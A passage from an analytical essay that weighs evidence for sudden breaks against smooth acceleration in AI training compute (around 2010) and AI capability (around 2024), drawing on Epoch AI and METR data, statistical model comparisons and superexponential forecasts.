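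The claim that large models split off into a separate group is different in kind from the claim about 2010, which is that a single series changed speed. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match. It was 0.76 standard deviations above the average of systems from around the same time, on a logarithmic scale. When they lowered the threshold so that the large group grew from 20 systems to 32, its doubling time rose from 10.3 months to 11.6. The large group's slow growth therefore doesn't depend much on the threshold, but its existence as a separate group might.

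The split would explain why OpenAI found such fast growth. The larger dataset gives a similar doubling time, 3.7 months, over nearly the same years as OpenAI's analysis. Sevilla and colleagues thought OpenAI's line was steep because the sample went from ordinary models to the first very large ones. Alternatively, there may have been only one trend, which slowed after 2017. They favored the split but were "not confident in the distinction", and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, listed the three eras among its "more speculative contributions".

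### A known cause

The best reason to believe in a break is that both the supply of compute and the demand for it changed around 2010. Before then, most researchers trained their models on ordinary processors and had little reason to want more compute than a normal research budget could buy. GPUs made much larger training runs affordable, and deep learning made them worthwhile. OpenAI similarly attributed the earlier, slower growth to limits on how much compute researchers could use and how much they were willing to pay for.

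Corporate money came next. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, sums that few university laboratories could spend on one experiment. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1. In 2026, company-wide spending on compute is still growing, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

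A plausible cause makes a change in the growth rate more credible, but doesn't show that the change was sudden. GPUs spread through the field over roughly seven years, and company budgets usually grow in stages. The history could fit a gradual change from 2005 to 2012 just as well as a sudden one in 2010.

It is also easy to find a cause for a break after seeing one. OpenAI found that AI's several "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little effect on the trend in training compute, although reasoning from causes alone would suggest that each one slowed its growth.

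### A steady rate since 2010

The regime view also predicts a constant doubling time after the break, and estimates from different periods have stayed remarkably close together:

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 | milestone systems | 5.3 months | 3.9 to 8.5 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2016 to 2022 | milestone systems | 6.7 months | 4.9 to 10.0 | Sevilla and colleagues |
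| 2010 to May 2024 | notable models | 5.9 months | 5.5 to 6.4 | Epoch AI |
| 2018 to May 2024 | ten largest at each date | 5.8 months | 5.2 to 6.5 | Epoch AI |
| 2020 to 2026 | leading language models | 5.2 months | 4.6 to 6.0 | Epoch AI |

(The intervals are 95% for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% for Epoch AI, whose yearly growth factors are converted here to doubling times.)

The two figures that run to May 2024 come from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, which also tested the trend on individual models. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 in 2020 predicts that the largest model would use 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and 4 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. This check was made after the fact. An analyst in mid-2020 would have been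 much less certain, because the data available then gave growth of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest.

How strongly the steady rate counts against a smooth curve depends on the curve. Take three that each match Sevilla and colleagues' averages, a doubling time of 21.3 months before 2010 and 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. The quadratic raises the growth rate by the same amount every year. In the second curve, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, by 4.7% a year. In the third, which is hyperbolic, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve reaches infinity, in 2027. Here are the doubling times they imply, in months:

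| Curve | 2010 to 2016 | 2016 to 2022 | 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regimes | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Quadratic | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Exponentially rising growth rate | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Hyperbolic | 7.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Estimated from data | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

The hyperbolic curve fits very poorly. The middle curve is at the edge of the interval for 2016 to 2022 and outside the interval for 2020 to 2026. The quadratic curve is inside all three intervals, so the steady growth rate since 2010 is not evidence against it.

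The quadratic fails on the earlier data instead. It accelerates so gently that it has to start with a negative growth rate to reach the modern one, so training compute would have fallen every year until about 1969. That is very hard to believe when computers were improving so fast. The middle curve avoids the fall, but it implies that compute took almost nine years to double in the early 1950s. A single smooth curve therefore has trouble matching both the slow growth before 2010 and the steady growth after it, which is a better argument for regimes than the steady growth alone.

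A smooth transition between two constant growth rates, spread over several years, would pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that the change was sudden. But growth on that curve accelerates once and then stops accelerating, so the curve differs from the piecewise-exponential model only in how long the change took.

### Has the pace held in 2025 and 2026?

The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November. It gives average growth of fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, which is the doubling time of 5.2 months in the table. This average would barely have moved if growth had slowed sharply in the past year.

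Individual models support the trend less clearly. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute doubled every 5.8 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which matches the trend. But at fivefold growth a year, someone should have trained a model with about eight times as much compute as Grok 4 by November 2026. The data don't show whether nobody did or whether companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell.

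Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's total, but Epoch AI points out that their growth will be tied more closely to total production as that share rises.

Even if the growth rate has been steady for over a decade, it results from several separate changes rather than a single law. For training runs since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of the run 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Run length can't keep growing like this. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs, and describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely under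 current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else sped up, the doubling time would go from 5.3 months to about 8.

### What formal fits have found since 2010

Sevilla and colleagues compared straight lines on either side of dates they had already chosen. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis did fit the date. It used 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024 and compared a simple exponential with a kink, a kink plus a jump, and a hyperbolic curve. For the two models with a break, it tried every date that left at least ten data points on each side and kept the one with the lowest BIC. This table shows each model's BIC minus that of the simple exponential, so a negative number favors the more complex model:

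| Series | Kink | Kink plus jump | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 |
| Ten largest at each date | −37.9 | −44.2 | +36.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 |
| Ten largest language models, from mid-2017 | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 |

No alternative clearly fits the trend for notable models as a whole better than a single exponential, although Epoch AI could not rule out some acceleration. The regime view implies this for the years after 2010.

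There is strong evidence that compute growth slowed among the largest models. When the two AlphaGo models are excluded, the best estimate for the date of the break is January 2018 (90% interval October 2016 to August 2019), with growth of 4.2-fold a year afterward. In 2023, Andrew Lohn found a similar slowdown, with a BIC difference of 32 in favor of a kink. The hyperbolic curve fits this series badly because it can only accelerate. The slowdown is also hard to reconcile with the simplest regime model, in which the only break is in 2010.

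Epoch AI suggested that training compute grew more slowly after 2018 because earlier deep-learning experiments had been small relative to the compute already available. Developers could catch up quickly by renting or buying more GPUs until they reached about 10²² FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation. It also didn't test whether a gradual slowdown fit the data better than a sudden one, which weakens the case for a sudden break in 2018.

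Growth in language models' training compute may have slowed for a simpler reason. These models started far below the largest models in other fields and grew very fast until they caught up around 2020. Their compute grew almost tenfold a year on average from mid-2017 to May 2024, but only about fivefold a year after the catch-up, much like that of the largest models overall. The kink in their trend therefore marks when they caught up and is weak evidence of how fast anyone could scale up compute.

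Including just the two AlphaGo models lowers the estimate of recent growth from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, though it doesn't change the best date for the kink. Their compute is also uncertain. Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, whereas a table published by Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, some 300 times less. Most of the compute went on simulated games that generated training data, so the two figures may differ because one counts those games and the other doesn't. Either way, the gap is far larger than the factor of two that Sevilla and colleagues allowed for.

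### How the sample could imitate a break

Researchers choose which models to include, and models from the same year differ enormously in training compute. GPT-3, from May 2020, used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 80,000 times as much as DeLighT, a language model from August of that year, which used 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The whole trend takes about eight years to grow by that factor. If the share of small models in the sample changes, the fitted line can bend even if developers are scaling up compute at the same rate as before.

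A change in the mix of models can look like a break in the trend, and this has happened in the dataset behind the three eras. When Sevilla and colleagues split the series at December 2017, the doubling time was 3.7 months before the split and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months over the whole period. Both halves can be faster than the whole only if the level drops between them, and the second trend line does start at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a twentieth of where the first one ended. The field is very unlikely to have suddenly cut its training compute by 95%. Instead, the first half ended with a cluster of very large models, and the second half included many smaller ones. A changepoint model that assumed all the points came from one population could easily place a jump there.

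The 2010 break is much less vulnerable to this. Small models can be removed by keeping only the systems that used more compute than any before them. Among these record-setters, the doubling time was 19.9 months up to 2009 and 7.2 months from then until 2016. The second figure is based on only seven systems and has a wide interval, from 3.1 to 11.9 months, but even the upper bound is below 14.4 months, the lower bound of the earlier interval. Growth after 2009 was also similar in vision, where compute doubled every 6.0 months, and in language, where it doubled every 4.8 months, so a shift from one field to another can't explain the speedup.

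By contrast, the evidence for a break in 2015 or 2016 nearly disappears among record-setters. With the same two AlphaGo models left out, the record-setters' training compute doubled every 7.5 months after the supposed break, almost exactly as fast as before. There may have been a jump in the level of compute, as Sevilla and colleagues thought, but there is no sign of a lasting change in its growth rate.

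The early data are also sparse and imprecise. They include nineteen systems over 58 years, about one every three years, and OpenAI aimed only to get its own pre-2012 estimates right within a factor of ten. Old papers that few people cited are harder to find than recent ones. Sevilla and colleagues expected that a larger sample would add more small recent systems than small old ones, which would slightly lengthen the estimated doubling time before 2010 and widen the contrast between the eras. Errors of this kind could make the date of the break uncertain by years, but they are unlikely to turn a doubling time of 21 months into one of 6.

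### The comparison nobody has published

Epoch AI's fits start in 2010, so they can't test whether a break happened then. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch acknowledged that the contrast between the periods before and after 2010 might reflect smooth acceleration, and left the question to future work. No analysis published since then appears to fit both a changepoint model and a smooth curve to the full record from the 1950s.

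A standard test for a break would not show whether the change in training compute was sudden or gradual. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026), a paper on the same problem in climate data, proves that if the true trend is a smooth polynomial curve, such a test will almost certainly report a break once the series is long enough. The test would probably find strong evidence of a break in training compute even if the change took a decade.

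A more useful analysis would use the smooth-transition model from the previous section to estimate how long the transition took. Only seven of the 123 systems date from 2010 and 2011, so the estimate would probably be a wide range.

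## The case for a break in AI capability in 2024

The record of AI capability is much shorter than the record of training compute, but for capability, analysts have estimated the date of the break instead of choosing it beforehand. Most of their estimates fall in the first half of 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model on 12 September 2024. This timing counts against the most popular explanation for the break, which is the arrival of reasoning models.

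### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues suspected in 2025 that progress had sped up. In their data, the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 on (95% interval 166 to 240), but every 143 days among models from 2024. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. If the long-run trend had still held, a model would have had a 0.6% chance of landing that far above it. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate test built from real open-source software problems, the doubling time was about 70 days. Kwa and colleagues thought this figure might be too low, because the test's estimates of how long humans take may be too short for the easier problems.

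The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* counts six data points behind METR's early remark about faster growth, and calls it "pretty speculative". The evidence became stronger in January 2026, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave results on an enlarged set of tasks. These are the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR gave them:

| Models released since | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged suite of 228 tasks |
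|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

METR did not retest any model from before 2023, so its long-run doubling time of 196.5 days combines old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new results for later models. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes the long-run doubling time on the original tasks but lies well below it on the new ones.

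Some of the faster growth comes from the change of tasks. On the enlarged suite, the time horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the trend differs slightly because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the original tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

All these figures predate a correction to METR's fitting procedure. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that until 3 March 2026 the procedure penalized steep success curves, which made every curve a little too flat and overstated the time horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

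The correction would barely affect the trend, lengthening the doubling time by about four days. At 89 days per doubling, the time horizon doubled about seven times between the end of February 2024 and November 2025, and a 20% cut at the end of that period would remove about a third of a doubling.

The human completion times could cause a larger error. METR measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In noisy data the largest values tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR assumes, and the best models' time horizons are probably too long. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Even if the newest model's horizon fell by 60% and the earlier ones stayed the same, the doubling time since early 2024 would rise only to about 109 days, still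 much shorter than 196 days.

### Epoch AI's two-segment fit

Epoch AI looked for a break in its own index, the ECI, by fitting a line with one kink and estimating the kink's date from the data. It scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 beat every earlier release. It then tried 5,000 dates for the kink, excluding the first and last tenth of the series, and kept the date that gave the smallest residual sum of squares.

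| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the kink | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |
| Points a year before | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speedup | 1.85-fold | 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, in which Epoch AI refitted the line to random resamples of the data. In 2,000 resamples, the kinked line scored better than the straight line on AIC 90% of the time and on BIC about 80%.

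On the original data, the kinked line has an AIC of 43.6 and a BIC of 47.0, while the straight line has an AIC of 48.8 and a BIC of 50.4. With best-fit parameters, the 17 scores are roughly 100 times as probable under the kinked line as under the straight line. AIC's penalty for the kinked line's two extra parameters reduces this ratio to 13.5, and BIC's larger penalty reduces it to an approximate Bayes factor of 5.7.

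A factor of 5.7 is moderate support for an acceleration but not for a sudden one, because Epoch AI compared the kinked line only with a straight one and left a smooth curve for later work. (Its April 2026 report, which compared eight curves, did include smooth ones.)

#### The flat year after GPT-4

The slope of 8.3 points a year averages over two very different periods. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, slightly faster than the pace after the supposed break. It rose by only 1.5 points over the next thirteen months, up to a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Then it climbed at almost 17 points a year again, reaching 154.0 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

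These numbers are consistent with AI progress pausing for a year after GPT-4 and then resuming its old speed. The early scores are too uncertain to establish this, since Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that excluding pre-2023 models does not substantially change its conclusions. Without those models, though, the period before the break includes only GPT-4 and the slow year that followed, so it provides a weak baseline.

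METR's data also show the pause. On the enlarged suite, GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and 3.6 minutes for the version from that November. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a time horizon of five or six minutes, so the time horizon had not doubled in fourteen months. It then rose to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 about 18 months later, doubling roughly every 96 days.

The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, doubling every six or seven months. Since spring 2024 it has grown about twice as fast, which suggests more than a return to the old pace. A trend that starts at the beginning of the flat year will still exaggerate the contrast. So will one that starts at the end of that year, because the first models after a pause may be catching up.

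The scale of the time horizon may account for part of the speedup. Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, and the leading models passed through most of that range in 2024. But the time horizon kept growing fast above that range, doubling every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes that November. The scale can therefore explain some of the speedup but probably not most of it.

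### How well do the fits agree on a date?

Several other analysts have fitted a kinked line to METR's data. One independent reanalysis found that the kinked line had a lower BIC than a straight line. The analyst then removed a random fifth of the frontier models, refitted the kinked line and repeated this a few thousand times. Half of the resulting break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, with the median in late April. The 5th percentile was the start of 2023 and the 95th was mid-May 2024.

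This range looks too narrow. Each trial keeps four-fifths of the same set of models, so the trials resemble one another much more than fresh samples would. For a simple average, the true standard error would be about twice the spread this procedure gives. Doubling the range is only a rough correction here, because a break date behaves less regularly than an average, but it would move the upper end to about the end of May 2024, still more than three months before the release of o1-preview.

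*I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, another forum post, used statistical software to date the break. The software placed it in March 2024 for the usual time horizon and in April 2024 for the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A line with a change in slope at the break had a better AIC score than either a straight line or a quadratic.

Korenblit, a data science student, fitted a Bayesian version that also allows for errors in the human times. The break again came in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Korenblit compared the kinked line with the straight one by stacking, a method that mixes models in the proportions that best predict data left out of the fit. The kinked line got 64% of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win" because the two lines fitted almost equally well.

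Korenblit built on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis that modelled the difficulty of each task separately. When the reanalysis included models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, it found a visible kink, and it says a single smooth trend fits poorly there. It did not fit a kinked line, because the computation would have taken too long.

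Epoch AI also applied its two-segment method to METR's data and got a later and smaller break than the others did, a 40% speedup in October 2024. The estimates are as follows:

| Analysis | Measure | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch AI | time horizon | October 2024 |
| Refits without a fifth of the models | time horizon | late April 2024 (median) |
| *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* | time horizon | March 2024 |
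| *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* | 80% time horizon | April 2024 |
| Korenblit | time horizon | early 2024 |

The cluster of dates in spring 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks because five of the six rows come from METR's tests, and errors in METR's tasks or human completion times would affect all five. The ECI is better evidence that the change is real because it combines many benchmarks, though it includes many of the same AI models. Within METR's data alone, different choices of method and models moved the date by seven months.

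### Why the break seems to come before its cause

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should have started in September 2024, when o1-preview was released. But most of the fits put the start four to seven months earlier, and Epoch AI's interval for the ECI ends on 19 August, also before the release.

The fits may not be able to date the break this precisely. Moving the kink from 8 April to 12 September 2024 and refitting the slopes makes Epoch AI's 17 frontier scores about a third as probable. That three-to-one ratio is weak evidence for April over September, so anyone with a good independent reason to expect a break in September could reasonably keep believing in one, regardless of the bootstrap interval.

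#### A jump can look like an earlier kink

Epoch AI's kinked line has to stay connected, so it can't show a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as faster growth, the line could only approximate the jump by steepening early, so that it reaches the higher level by the time the new models arrive.

Epoch AI published separate trends in September 2026 that show how large this effect could be. The trend for the 10 record-setting models without reasoning rises by 6.4 points a year, and the trend for the 13 record-setting reasoning models rises by 14.2 points a year. On 12 September 2024, the first trend is at 132.6 and the second is at 137.3, a gap of 4.7 points.

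If the reasoning line is extended backward from o1-preview, it falls 7.8 points a year relative to the other line, so the 4.7-point gap between them closes after 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years. The lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. In general, if a trend jumps by J and its slope increases by D a year at the same moment, the two lines cross J/D years before the actual change.

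A least-squares fit would normally place the kink between the crossing and the true date, because the models released between February and September 2024 lie below the extension of the reasoning line and shift the kink later. 8 April is in that range.

The 17 scores behind the April date are consistent with this explanation. Fitting separate lines before and after the release of o1-preview gives a gap of 4.7 points at the release date and a BIC of 46.3, compared with 47.0 for the connected line. Both models use four fitted values, because the release date is not estimated from the scores. The difference in BIC is far too small to favor either a kink in April or a jump and a kink in September.

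In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI also found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and improved two to three times as fast as other models. It found both effects on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests.

#### Models without reasoning also sped up

A jump in September 2024 can't be the whole explanation, because non-reasoning models were already improving faster by then. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the top score among these models rose only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, then 11.1 points over the following year, ending with GPT-4.5. The slope of 6.4 averages these two years, so it is too steep for the first and too shallow for the second.

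Part of the faster rise came before o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 points more than Claude 3 Opus after less than four months, a gain that would take six and a half months at the average slope. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, slightly above o1-mini (136.6), the better of the first two reasoning models on the index. Measurement error could explain some of the apparent change in pace, since GPT-4's 90% interval is 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of that range, the first year was not flat.

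METR's original results show the same sequence more clearly:

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | no | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | yes | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | no | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 39 minutes |

The time horizon doubled with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. o1-preview added little, and a model without reasoning overtook it within six weeks. The uncertainty intervals are wide, from 9 to 34 minutes for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects all these models together, so their order is more reliable than any single value.

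The ECI was already accelerating when it jumped visibly with the first reasoning models in September 2024. But on METR's software tasks, faster growth began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and September 2024 is not a natural breakpoint. There may have been two changes a few months apart, which a model with one kink has to combine into a single date.

The contrast between 6 and 14 points a year also overstates what reasoning contributed. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is partly between an earlier period and a later one. In their last year at the frontier, non-reasoning models gained about 11 points, much closer to 14. Nobody can observe whether they would have kept up that pace, because the leading developers stopped competing with such models in early 2025.

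### What might have caused it

There are three main candidate explanations for a break in 2024. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The second is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The third is greater use of inference compute, the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model.

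Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and inference compute all increased over the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. A model that writes a long chain of thought uses more inference compute, and developers used reinforcement learning to make such chains productive. Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a label for all three changes and does not claim that any one of them was responsible.

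Built-in chain of thought came too late to explain the improvement in the first half of 2024. Reinforcement learning could have started earlier, since a developer can use it without producing a model that writes long chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software engineering for its time that some observers suspected Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning. That would explain why the time horizon rose before o1-preview, but it is a guess based on the model's performance rather than on known details of its training.

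Developers have long used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers provide the reward, to make models more helpful. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in early 2022, two years before the estimated breaks, so its introduction doesn't match their timing. If reinforcement learning caused the speedup, the important change was probably the move to tasks with answers that a computer can check.

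The pattern across subjects supports this. According to Epoch AI, the three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and so reward a model millions of times without human help. A fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This test also involves writing code, but the model gets only five attempts and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such settings.

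If chain of thought had improved reasoning in general, WeirdML scores should have started rising faster too. But the series includes only about a year of models from before the change, so a break could easily go undetected. A break on tests that developers trained for also doesn't necessarily mean that AI improved faster at everything.

Kwa and colleagues provide a different kind of clue by classifying failed attempts at METR's tasks. They looked at 31 failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1:

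| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The largest change is that o1 seldom got stuck repeating the same mistake. Training that rewards finishing a task would make such repetition less likely, as would a chain of thought in which the model can detect its errors. The counts are compatible with o1 being better at reasoning, because it solved more of the tasks and the ones it failed were harder.

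#### Whether the faster pace is a stable regime

The cause of the faster pace affects how long it should last. If developers had used very little of their computing power for reinforcement learning before 2024, they could quickly increase that share many times over. Once reinforcement learning used a large share of the total, its compute could grow only as fast as the total did. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that progress will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. The rapid growth of language models' training compute before 2020 ended in much the same way, when it caught up with that of the largest models in other fields.

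The ECI showed no such slowdown up to mid-2026. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Both rates are almost 15 points a year. All 13 record-setting reasoning models lie within about two points of a straight line fitted to them.

This steadiness is probably the best evidence for treating the period since 2024 as a regime. Epoch AI's original fit ended in December 2025, so the 2026 models did not affect its slope of 15.5 points a year, yet they have stayed close to that pace. A smoothly accelerating curve would have predicted faster growth in 2026 than in the earlier period. But over less than two years the predicted difference could be small, and 13 scores with errors of two or three points each would not reveal it.

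## The case for a smooth, ever-faster curve

The best arguments for smooth acceleration rest less on recent data than on where the trend must end up and what drives it.

### An infinite horizon at a finite date

Kwa and colleagues draw the simplest argument from the definition of the time horizon. An AI that could match human experts on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, even if it weren't all-powerful. An exponential is finite at every date, so the trend would have to grow faster than any exponential to reach infinity when that AI arrived.

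The logic is sound, but it gives no date. Suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year, and an extra term adds a total of 1/(t₀ − t) doublings, which becomes infinite at t₀. The extra term adds only 1/400 of a doubling a year twenty years before t₀, too little to measure, but a full doubling a year one year before t₀. The data could therefore look exponential for almost two decades even if the time horizon becomes infinite at t₀.

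The trend could also slow down first. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that the time horizon has grown exponentially because compute has. The paper finds that if OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability about seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

AI could also reach very long tasks without a superexponential trend. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes is about 14 doublings short of 80,000 hours, the length of a 40-year working life. An ordinary exponential that doubles every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, would reach 80,000 hours by spring 2029.

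Another problem is that an AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite time horizon. METR requires the same success rate at all lengths, but people also fail more often at longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2025), a forum post that reanalyses METR's data, puts the 50% time horizon of the people METR timed at only 98 minutes. A model's time horizon would become infinite only if its success rate stopped falling as tasks got longer.

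### Measuring AI against people

The forum post proposes comparing AI with people directly. Its human-relative horizon is the longest task at which an AI is more reliable than METR's human participants. METR's formula for the chance of success can be rewritten as a straight line:

log-odds of success = A − B·log₂ t

Here t is the length in minutes, A is the log-odds at one minute, and B is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling of length. The 50% time horizon is where the log-odds are zero, so log₂ t = A/B. The human-relative horizon is where the AI's line crosses the human line:

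log₂ t = (A of AI − A of humans) / (B of AI − B of humans)

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes, but it was more reliable than the human participants on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The participants did better than GPT-5 on longer tasks because their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

If an AI's B falls to the human value while its A stays higher, the denominator reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. This can happen at a finite date without any acceleration in the AI's underlying abilities. Suppose an AI's A exceeds the human value by 0.8, and the gap in B shrinks by 0.05 with each new model:

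| Gap in B | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 minutes |
| 0.15 | 40 minutes |
| 0.10 | 4.3 hours |
| 0.05 | 46 days, counting 24 hours a day |
| 0 | infinite |

Here the AI improves by the same amount each time, and the explosive growth comes entirely from dividing by a shrinking number. Hyperbolic growth in this measure is therefore quite plausible, but it isn't evidence that AI research is speeding up.

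A hyperbola fits the data well. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% time horizon over the same period. The post compared an exponential with a hyperbola using Akaike weights, which convert differences in AIC into shares of support that sum to 1. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola got 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. For METR's measure, the hyperbola got 0.45 and the exponential 0.55, nearly a tie. The comparison excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their measurements were questionable, and according to the post, the weights depend heavily on which models are included.

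Claude Opus 4.5's results came out when the analysis was mostly finished. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released days earlier. Claude's horizon was so large because its B of 0.40 was almost down to the human 0.38, which made the formula divide by nearly zero.

Claude's human-relative horizon of 840,000 years depends on how well the human participants did. The line fitted to their results gives them about a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks, and METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish long ones. If better-motivated people would succeed half the time, Claude's horizon drops to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.

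The estimate is almost as sensitive to Claude's own B, which METR's fitting procedure at the time slightly underestimated. If the true value is 0.45 and A stays the same, Claude's human-relative horizon is only about a day and a half.

The post's projected date for AI to overtake people at every task length moves much less. The hyperbola gives September 2026 based on how METR's participants performed, and April 2027 if people could do 80% of the 16-hour tasks. But extending the trend in B for OpenAI's models alone gives about 2029. That trend is noisy, so the post relies more on extrapolating the horizon.

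### If each doubling is easier than the last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a different argument in the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If so, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the one before. The forecasters gave shrinking doubling times about a 40% chance and a constant doubling time about the same. In both cases, they added a further speedup from AI-assisted research.

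In the superexponential version, every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes T, the next takes 0.9T, then 0.81T, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10T, ten times the length of the first. The forecast started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, which puts infinity 45 months after the start:

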